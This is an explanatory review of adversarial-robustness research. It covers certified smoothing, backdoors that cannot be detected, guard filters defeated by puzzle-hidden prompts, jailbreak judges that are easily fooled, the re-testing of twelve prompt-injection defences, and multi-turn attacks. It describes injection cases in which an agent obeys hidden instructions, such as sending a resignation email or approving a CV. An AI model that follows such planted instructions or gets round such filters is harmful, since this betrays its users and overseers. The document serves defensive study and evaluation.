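The 2022 classifier scored 88.6% on ordinary pictures without smoothing. At a radius of 3.0, an older method by Yang and colleagues scored 23.4%, better than either. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report new best results on ImageNet in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They noticed that the diffusion model misjudges the noise and so produces slightly unnatural pictures. They trained the classifier on the most confusing of these.

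These radii are small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255, the usual bound for ImageNet, moves the picture a distance of about 6.1. That distance is twelve times the radius at which the best 2022 system certified 71.1%, so the 71.1% cannot be compared with the robust accuracies that RobustBench lists.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each picture and report that cleaning and classifying each copy took 1.5 seconds, which would come to about four hours per certificate. Without a certificate, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds to process a picture using 100 copies, but it declined to answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified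 Robustness* (2026) approximates how noise passes through the network, so it needs fewer samples, and reports certifying pictures almost ten times faster than standard smoothing.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer may be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would be certified on all of them. Cullen and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can also be certified if the attacker has moved the picture far enough into the wrong class. In a test, developers know the right labels and can count only correct answers, but those labels aren't available when the system is in use. The objection is weaker if attackers can't change a picture by more than the certified radius, because the system then gives the same answer as it would for the original.

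The guarantee covers only the stated kind of change, which usually excludes even slight rotations and sideways shifts, and it does not protect against backdoors or model theft. Researchers have adapted smoothing to some other threats. For example, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to attackers who alter the labels of training examples.

Attackers can also exploit the certification process. They can force a smoothed classifier to decline to answer by making the vote almost even, which takes a change slightly smaller than the radius. They can also use certificates to rule out places to search for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

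### Differential privacy

Goodfellow and Papernot suggested differential privacy as a model for defences, because its guarantee requires no assumptions about what an attacker knows or can do. It therefore also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A randomised training method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible trained models:

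probability of a model in S from one dataset ≤ e^k × probability of a model in S from the other

With k = 0.1, adding one person's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Even an attacker who knows everyone else's record can therefore learn little about that person from the model.

This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to adversarial examples, because a classifier's answer has to depend on the picture. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, the answer should change, so a proof of robustness has to assume a limit on how much the attacker can alter. Lecuyer and colleagues adapted the mathematics of differential privacy to prove their smoothing guarantee, but it holds only for changes within a certain radius, which is smaller than the radius Cohen and colleagues proved.

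### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet. Theorems support each of the first three explanations, but only under particular assumptions.

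Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that for some data no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Their proof uses the fact that if a region covers half of a sphere in many dimensions, almost every point on the sphere is close to that region. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one point in seven million is more than 0.1 away from it. So if a class covers at most half the sphere and its examples are evenly spread, nearly all of them can be misclassified after a small change.

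Pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere. For a class that the classifier assigns at most half the cube, the share of its pictures that are misclassified or within a distance ε of an error is at least:

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if its pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube. In that case, at least 99.97% of its pictures are misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a misclassified picture.

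Real photographs are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If each of a picture's 3,072 values varies evenly over only a tenth of its range, U is 10^3,072 and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 33.5. An attacker could turn any picture completely grey with a change of 27.7 or less, so the theorem sets no useful limit for such a class.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether more pixels make pictures easier to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the limit on robustness grew in step with the picture. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 pictures with 3,072 values, even after the classifiers were adversarially trained. They concluded that a picture's complexity matters more than its size. They said the question of whether adversarial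 examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a later result that adversarial examples are avoidable only if each class occupies a share of the input space that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Photographs may well meet this condition. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in CIFAR-10 are well separated. This finding and people's ability to recognise altered pictures also suggest that a robust classifier exists for such images. Even for data that don't meet the condition, the theorem need not apply to a classifier that may answer "don't know", though attackers can then alter pictures to produce that answer.

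### Does robustness take more data?

A model can be accurate on ordinary examples after very little training and still be easy to attack. Suppose each example consists of 3,072 numbers. Each number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, or the reverse, with random noise of typical size 4. A developer with a single labelled example can use its numbers as the weights of a linear model. The weights are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel across so many numbers, and the model classifies more than 99% of new examples correctly.

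The attacker can exploit the noise in every weight, so changing each input by about 0.3 brings a typical score down to zero. If the developer averages 16 examples, the noise in the weights falls from 4 to 1, and the attacker has to change each input by about 0.86 for the same effect.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that no learning method avoids this problem. In their version, which has d inputs, the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d. One training example is enough for 99% accuracy when there is no attack, but if the attacker may change each input by up to ε, any method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples to be robust. The limit holds even if the attacker never sees the trained model.

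The theorem describes an artificial kind of data, but image classifiers show a similar pattern. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training classified almost all of its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. More training data should help, and the later gains from hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures suggest that it does.

The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of input. If every input is either +1 or −1 and the attacker can change it by less than 1, the developer can undo the attack by rounding each input back, and one example is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the data it needed. Colour photographs have many intermediate shades, so simple rounding can't restore them.

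Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle. They proved that under common assumptions, a method with unlimited computing power can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples, if one exists. For Schmidt and colleagues' data, a number of examples roughly proportional to d would be enough.

### Robust models that training can't find

Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task in which computation is the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. A simple linear rule classifies ordinary examples correctly, but small changes to them make it fail. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But it depends on a few randomly chosen directions in high-dimensional noise. The two classes are far apart along these directions, yet their averages and many other statistics match those of plain noise.

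A learning method that relies on averages over the data therefore gets almost no information about these directions. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the number of queries any such method needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This result covers most known learning methods, including the gradient-based training used for neural networks. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended it to all efficient methods, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

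Nobody has shown that photographs hide the differences between classes like this. Adversarial training has also improved a good deal since 2018, which would be surprising if classifying photographs were as hard as the artificial task. The theorem also would not apply if a developer knew something about the hidden directions and built that knowledge into the model.

Computational difficulty can also help defenders. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a task in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with limited computing power is much less likely to find them. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of difficulty, but researchers would still need a way to build it into practical classifiers.

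### Is detecting attacks easier?

A system that can reject suspicious pictures seems to have an easier task than one that must classify them all correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels an original picture, and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by up to 8/255 per pixel. A developer can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4/255:

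1. Run the detector on the picture received. If the detector accepts it, return the label.
2. If not, search all pictures within 4/255 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that label.

If the attacker changed the original by at most 4/255, the search area includes the original, so the search can always find a picture that the detector accepts. Any picture in the search area is within 8/255 of the original, so if the detector accepts it, its label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

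Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. If a detector achieves 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the theorem implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Many of these detectors failed when other researchers re-tested them.

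The search in the second step would take far too long for a deep network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a practical detector. For the same reason, Bubeck and colleagues' limit on computation doesn't extend to detectors, though Schmidt and colleagues' limit on data does, at half the distance. Tramèr argues that a practical detector would still be surprising, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. A service that blocks users after several suspicious inputs can also use a weaker detector than the theorem describes.

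### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The attacker may also be the company that trained the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how the company could add a backdoor using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. A customer who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out. The model could therefore pass every test for adversarial examples that uses only inputs and outputs, and the company could still control its answers.

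Another of the paper's backdoors is undetectable even to someone who can inspect all the parameters and training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. This proof applies only to certain methods that learn from randomly chosen features, not to all neural networks.

The threat is realistic, since many organisations use models that others have trained. Customers can avoid it by training the model themselves, or perhaps by supplying the random numbers for training and checking that the company used them. Inspecting the finished model is not enough in the cases the theorems cover.

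### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers often protect a language model with a guard classifier, a separate model that screens its inputs or outputs. The guard is usually smaller, to save time and money. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a guard can fail because it is smaller than the model it protects, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. These are encrypted messages that a sender can create quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation.

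Ball and colleagues show that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, that defeats every filter that runs much faster than the model. Each prompt hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem covers only filters that let most innocent prompts through, because a filter could stop the attack by rejecting everything.

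Ball and colleagues proved a similar limit for filters that check the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. This limit applies only when the harm itself is hard to recognise, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

The theorem about prompts proves that some vulnerable model exists, and the model in the proof was built to open the puzzle and obey. Ball and colleagues concede that it is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses often become real. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. Ball and colleagues also conclude that no external filter can make a model safe. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which doesn't show that existing models have this weakness.

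A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle too, and one that reads the model's internal calculations might detect the request once the model has solved the puzzle. The model itself could also refuse the request. But a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and its developers would have to make sure attackers couldn't fool the filter as well.

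## Why are language models harder to defend?

Most of the tests described so far concern image classifiers and limit how far an attacker may change each pixel. Many researchers have since turned to language models. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the situation is now worse, because a decade of work left even the simple image problem largely unsolved and the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, helped break many of the image defences.

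### A jailbreak compared with an image attack

| | Image attack within 8/255 | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition |
| Allowed inputs | Pictures within 8/255 of the original at every pixel | Any text, over any number of messages |
| Search for an attack | Small steps along the gradient | Mostly trial and error, often by people |
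| Check for success | Compare two labels | Judge a piece of writing |
| System under test | Usually a fixed model that researchers can inspect | Often a commercial service that changes without notice |

An attack on an image classifier has worked if the classifier labels an altered picture of a cat as a dog, but with a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. A model might respond to a request for bomb-making instructions by describing a device that would never work, and people without expertise have trouble recognising that it wouldn't. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. A user can ask a model to repeat a harmful text that the user has supplied, but Rando and colleagues point out that this reveals no meaningful new weakness.

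Researchers limit changes to a picture so that the right label stays the same. A language model should never give instructions for making explosives, whatever the user writes, so there is no reason to exclude any input from the threat model. But without a limit on how far an input can be changed, researchers have no common scale for comparing defences and no radius within which to certify a model.

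Attackers who have a copy of a model's parameters can also train it further, or remove parts of it, until it stops refusing. Research on image classifiers leaves out such attacks, because an attacker who can retrain a classifier can trivially make it inaccurate. An attacker who wants harmful information from a language model doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

Text also makes the attacker's search harder. A pixel's brightness can change from 100 to 101, but the word "cat" can't be changed by a small amount. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. An attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it usually leads to numbers that match no token. The attacker then has to choose a real token instead, and changing a single word can affect the model's response unpredictably.

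*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known gradient method that tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to write 20 tokens. The search is difficult mainly because the gradient is less reliable for text than for pictures. The number of possibilities matters less, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 texts of that length, far fewer than the 10^3,780 altered versions of one small picture. Attackers on language models also lack a loss that measures harm, so they use a stand-in, such as how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing.

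This difficulty hurts defenders more than attackers. People can still invent jailbreaks, for example by giving the model a role to play or spreading a request over several messages. But defenders need a program that produces strong new attacks, both for every step of adversarial training and for quick, reliable testing. Developers have mostly had to train on attacks they already know, add filters, or alter inputs at random. Rando and colleagues argue that nobody can analyse or quantify the security of the resulting systems in a well-defined way.

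Companies also update commercial systems without saying so. If an attack that worked in March fails in April, researchers can't tell whether the company retrained the model, added a filter or blocked that particular text.

Other research problems have become vaguer in the same way. "Unlearning" used to mean removing the influence of one training example, which a developer could do exactly by retraining without it. Researchers now try to make a model forget a whole subject, such as the Harry Potter books, though the model may also have learned the plot from reviews and encyclopaedia articles. Prompt injection is a partial exception, because the attacker often wants the agent to take a particular action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether it did.

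### Judges that are models themselves

Researchers usually use another model, called a judge, to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. Rando and colleagues list several faults in this method. Many judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. And if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter.

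*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts on 596 answers with the majority verdict of people. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

These differences have a large effect on the reported attack success rate:

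measured rate = true rate × recall / precision

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a true rate of 40%. With the precision and recall above, the trained classifier would flag 47% of the answers as harmful. A general model with a precision of 0.9 would flag 29% if its recall were 0.65, and less than 3% if its recall were 0.06. A developer could therefore make a defence look excellent just by choosing a judge with low recall.

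The scoring method can even change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that Andriushchenko and colleagues scored in two ways. Under fixed rules, it succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

The general models in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* were also easy to mislead. Adding harmless-looking text around a harmful answer, without altering the answer, changed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. Such errors matter most when a program learns to attack by maximising a score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.

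A judge can still be good enough if researchers check it. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five errors counted a safe answer as harmful, so the judge made the defences look slightly worse than they were. But 97 answers is a small sample, and a judge that works well on one set may do badly on another.

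### Twelve defences re-tested

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the lesson of the broken image defences to language models by re-testing twelve defences with adaptive attacks. Developers had tested most new defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. A later version of the paper is in the programme of the USENIX Security Symposium of August 2026.

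They used four kinds of attack, all of which propose an input, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and revise them:

- Gradient attacks use the method for choosing tokens described above. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and the researchers train it on the scores.
- In evolutionary search, a language model produces variations on the best attempts so far.
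- People write and improve attacks by hand.

The defences fall into four families. The table gives the result of the most successful automated attack on each.

| Family | Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Over 95% |
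| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | 90% or more for each |
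| Filtering | PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks that a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For Meta SecAlign, which hardly reduced an agent's performance in Li and Zhao's tests, the reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. Nasr and colleagues largely followed each defence's own test procedure, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the results.

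MELON relied on attackers not knowing about the second run, an assumption that Kerckhoffs's principle warns against. Even without that information, an attacking program succeeded in 76% of cases, because some attacks happened to work only in the first run. Once the program had a full description of the defence, it quickly found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

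The results also show that a fixed list of attacks can reveal little about how vulnerable a model is. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so no defence could improve the score. But evolutionary search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Several defences also made the agents much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their modest protection if developers adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms.

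Nasr and colleagues slightly overstate one conclusion when they write that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add no robustness. This is true for three of the four models they tested, but Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% of the 80 scenarios. They expect that more attempts would raise the lower figure, which is plausible because their search varied a good deal from run to run, but they did not test this.

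They also left out defences in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material (discussed in the next section), because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. The re-test therefore shows that these twelve defences fail and that their developers' tests had not revealed it, but it doesn't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

### People compared with automated search

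More than 500 people competed to hijack agents for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which agents had a defence. Nasr and colleagues report that in every challenge, at least one person succeeded.

People and evolutionary search could be compared on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 20 of them (69%), and people collectively succeeded on all 29.

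The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could look for an attack, while the search ran only once per scenario, with up to 800 attempts. Even if each of 200 people had only a 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. Nasr and colleagues think the search would do considerably better with several independent runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

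Most individual attempts in the competition failed. Fewer than 1% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting worked. In some challenges, however, submissions succeeded more often when the model had a defence. For example, the success rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.8% without Protect AI's filter and 32.5% with it. This doesn't prove that the filter weakened the model, because the people who attempted each challenge may have differed in skill and effort.

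For now, a developer who tests a defence only with automated attacks is likely to miss some attacks that people would find. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try as well.

### One message or a whole conversation

Many safety tests send a model one message and judge one answer. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared this kind of test with attacks that continue over several messages. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. They tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single messages and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, splitting it up or escalating gradually.

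| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looked much safer than Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn results but less safe in the multi-turn results. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved its multi-turn rate.

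For all three Amazon Nova models, multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often than single-turn attacks, which reveals a problem with the comparison. An attacker who may send several messages can stop after the first, so with the same requests and equally good attacks, the multi-turn rate should be at least as high as the single-turn rate. Gilmer and colleagues treat such a "hardness inversion" as a sign of a faulty test. Cisco used different collections of attacks for the two tests, so the gap between them reflects the choice of attacks as well as the number of messages.

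The multi-turn figures are also less precise than they look. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 would be about four percentage points either way if the attacks were independent, but it could be as much as nine if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Conley and Chang reused Cisco's success labels without rechecking them, and they don't say how many came from people and how many from automated judges. They also chose many prompts that were likely to work, so the rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

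Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the study, it concludes that companies need protection outside the model, such as filters and monitoring, and mentions its product Cisco AI Defense. Chang conceded in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such protection reduces the risk without eliminating it.

*MultiTurnPSB* (2026) supports the main finding. It tested medical safety by having one language model attack two others over four messages. After the first message, GPT-4.1-mini had given unsafe answers in 34.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31.8%, a difference that chance could explain. By the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8%, and the two models differed by a factor of 19. About half of the attacker's second messages to GPT-4.1-mini just restated the request. Claude explicitly identified the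 manipulation in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth.

*MultiBreak* (2026) tried to keep the harmful goals the same in its single-message and conversation tests, which Cisco did not do. It found that attacks made over a conversation succeeded more often than single-message attacks, and that the gap widened as conversations got longer.

An attacker can also benefit from several attempts when the model remembers nothing of the earlier ones. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tests agents this way. The attacker sees each response and changes its approach, but the agent treats every attempt as new. First attempts succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time, so a single-turn test would have made the agents look almost perfectly secure.

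### Are language models becoming more secure?

Rando and colleagues consider several replies to their pessimism, including that researchers are finally working on the right problem. Real attackers were never limited to pixel changes of 8/255, as Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018, and a realistic problem is bound to be messier than a toy one. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating an attack on a real system can be valuable, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. But they want papers that aim at scientific understanding to study narrower problems in which researchers can measure progress. For example, a threat model could let the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix to a request.

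Such a problem might be as artificial as the image bound, but that bound let researchers establish that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to about 74% in seven years. There is no comparable series of measurements for jailbreaks, because the attacks, judges and models keep changing.

Jailbreaks are hard to prevent because the model must also stay useful. A language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier has to recognise guacamole when it is there and never see it in a picture of a cat. Some argue that this difference should make jailbreaks easier to prevent than adversarial examples, but a model could avoid every forbidden output by refusing every request. Rando and colleagues add that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can break a forbidden question into parts that each look harmless.

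Some researchers hope to detect forbidden answers from patterns in the model's internal calculations, however the user phrases the request. Rando and colleagues point out that similar methods seemed to detect adversarial images until Carlini and Wagner bypassed them, and cite work that has already defeated some of the new methods.

The most direct reply is that newer models are harder to attack, and Nasr and colleagues' own results partly support this. Without any added defence, their search succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, but in only 75% against GPT-5 Mini. When it succeeded, it typically needed 58 attempts against GPT-5 Mini, compared with 13 or 14 against the other two. Cisco's figures are mixed. The success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 28.87% for Nova Lite to 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite, but rose from 23.50% for GPT-5.2 to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from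 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16.20% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both increases could be due to chance, because there were so few conversations.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but argue that a lower average failure rate doesn't make them secure in the worst case. Most models still produce harmful answers under some attack, and researchers can't measure the worst case well enough to know whether it is improving. In the competition, for example, more than 99% of submissions against one defended model failed, but people still got past its defences.

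Lowering a model's average failure rate helps more with some harms than others. If a chatbot insults one customer in 10,000 instead of one in 100, its owner has solved most of the problem. But a single success may be enough for an attacker who wants a working recipe for a weapon, because the attacker can pass the recipe on. A lower average also helps more when attempts are limited. If an attacker needs 58 attempts instead of 13, a service has many more chances to notice and block the account, but this doesn't help when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

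## Can a system be secure if its model can be fooled?

Nasr and colleagues left some agent designs out of their re-test. The developers of those designs accept that an attacker may fool the language model, and they limit what the model can do afterwards. These limits matter most for agents, which read text from strangers and can also send emails, delete files or spend the user's money.

### Instructions and data in one text

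A language model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens that contains its developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page it has fetched. Nothing in that calculation separates commands from information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. An applicant can hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

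Websites have long had a similar problem with SQL, the language in which programs query databases. Attackers typed SQL commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's data separate from the command so that the database never runs it. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train a model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

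Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent instead followed instructions in a malicious email it found in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Neither statement is a proof, and David C's argument concerns the way current models process text.

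OpenAI's main response is to search for new attacks with an automated attacker and train the agent against them. David C puts more weight on ordinary software that restricts the agent whatever its model produces. He cites a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do. He suggests that a language model may not be suitable where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

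### One request, step by step

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, one of the first major designs of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines Willison's idea of using two separate models with information-tracking methods that security researchers have developed since the 1970s. Suppose a user writes "send the report to the address in Bob's email".

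1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches Bob's email, asks a second model to find the address in it, fetches the report and sends the report to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
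4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag recording that it came from Bob's email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags. A policy might, for example, allow the report to go only to people who already have access to it.

Now suppose the email also contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox. These may fool the second model completely, but it has no tools for forwarding anything, and its answer can't add a step to the program the planning model has already written. At most, it can return a wrong address, which the policy then has to catch.

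Writing the policy for this request is hard because the right address and an attacker's address would both come from Bob's email, so they would carry the same tag. If the policy accepts any address from the email, the attacker may receive the report, but if it rejects them all, the agent can't do what the user asked. The developer needs some other information, such as a list of approved recipients, or has to let the user decide. Even a careful user may approve the wrong address if someone has taken over Bob's account.

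### What CaMeL guarantees

If the interpreter works correctly, text from outside can't change the steps in the program, and data can go only where the policies allow. This holds however easily the second model is fooled, and even if the attacker knows exactly how CaMeL works, which is the standard Kerckhoffs set for ciphers.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo, the simulated agent tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

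*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which favours a rival system, reran the tests independently and got less favourable results. It found that CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but that its usefulness collapsed. With the policies off, some injections got through. Two of these came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file called for, so the file's author could again control what the agent did.

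CaMeL's developers recorded two successful injections in their own tests. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, which the developers place outside their threat model. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly counted this as a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems fail on the same few cases, and attributes this to a limit of the whole approach. If a user lets a document decide what happens, tracking where each value came from can't show whether the document's author has abused that trust.

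CaMeL also doesn't check whether information is true. If the user asks for a summary of Bob's email, instructions hidden in the email can still make the second model write a false one. The guarantee assumes that the user's request contains no malicious instructions, though people sometimes paste in text from a web page. The planning model writes its programs in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says this language still has features that make programs hard to check, and recommends one designed for security instead.

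The same paper explains that an ordinary sandbox would not be enough, because if it lets the agent send email at all, a hijacked agent can email confidential data to the attacker. CaMeL can allow one email and block another, depending on where the contents came from. But *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple prompts and filters, because its planning model has to write longer outputs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's loss of usefulness will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

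Better planning won't help if the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next. Atlas looks at each web page before choosing where to click, so a program written in advance can cover only its simplest tasks. This may be partly why OpenAI considers firm security guarantees difficult.

### Design patterns and what they give up

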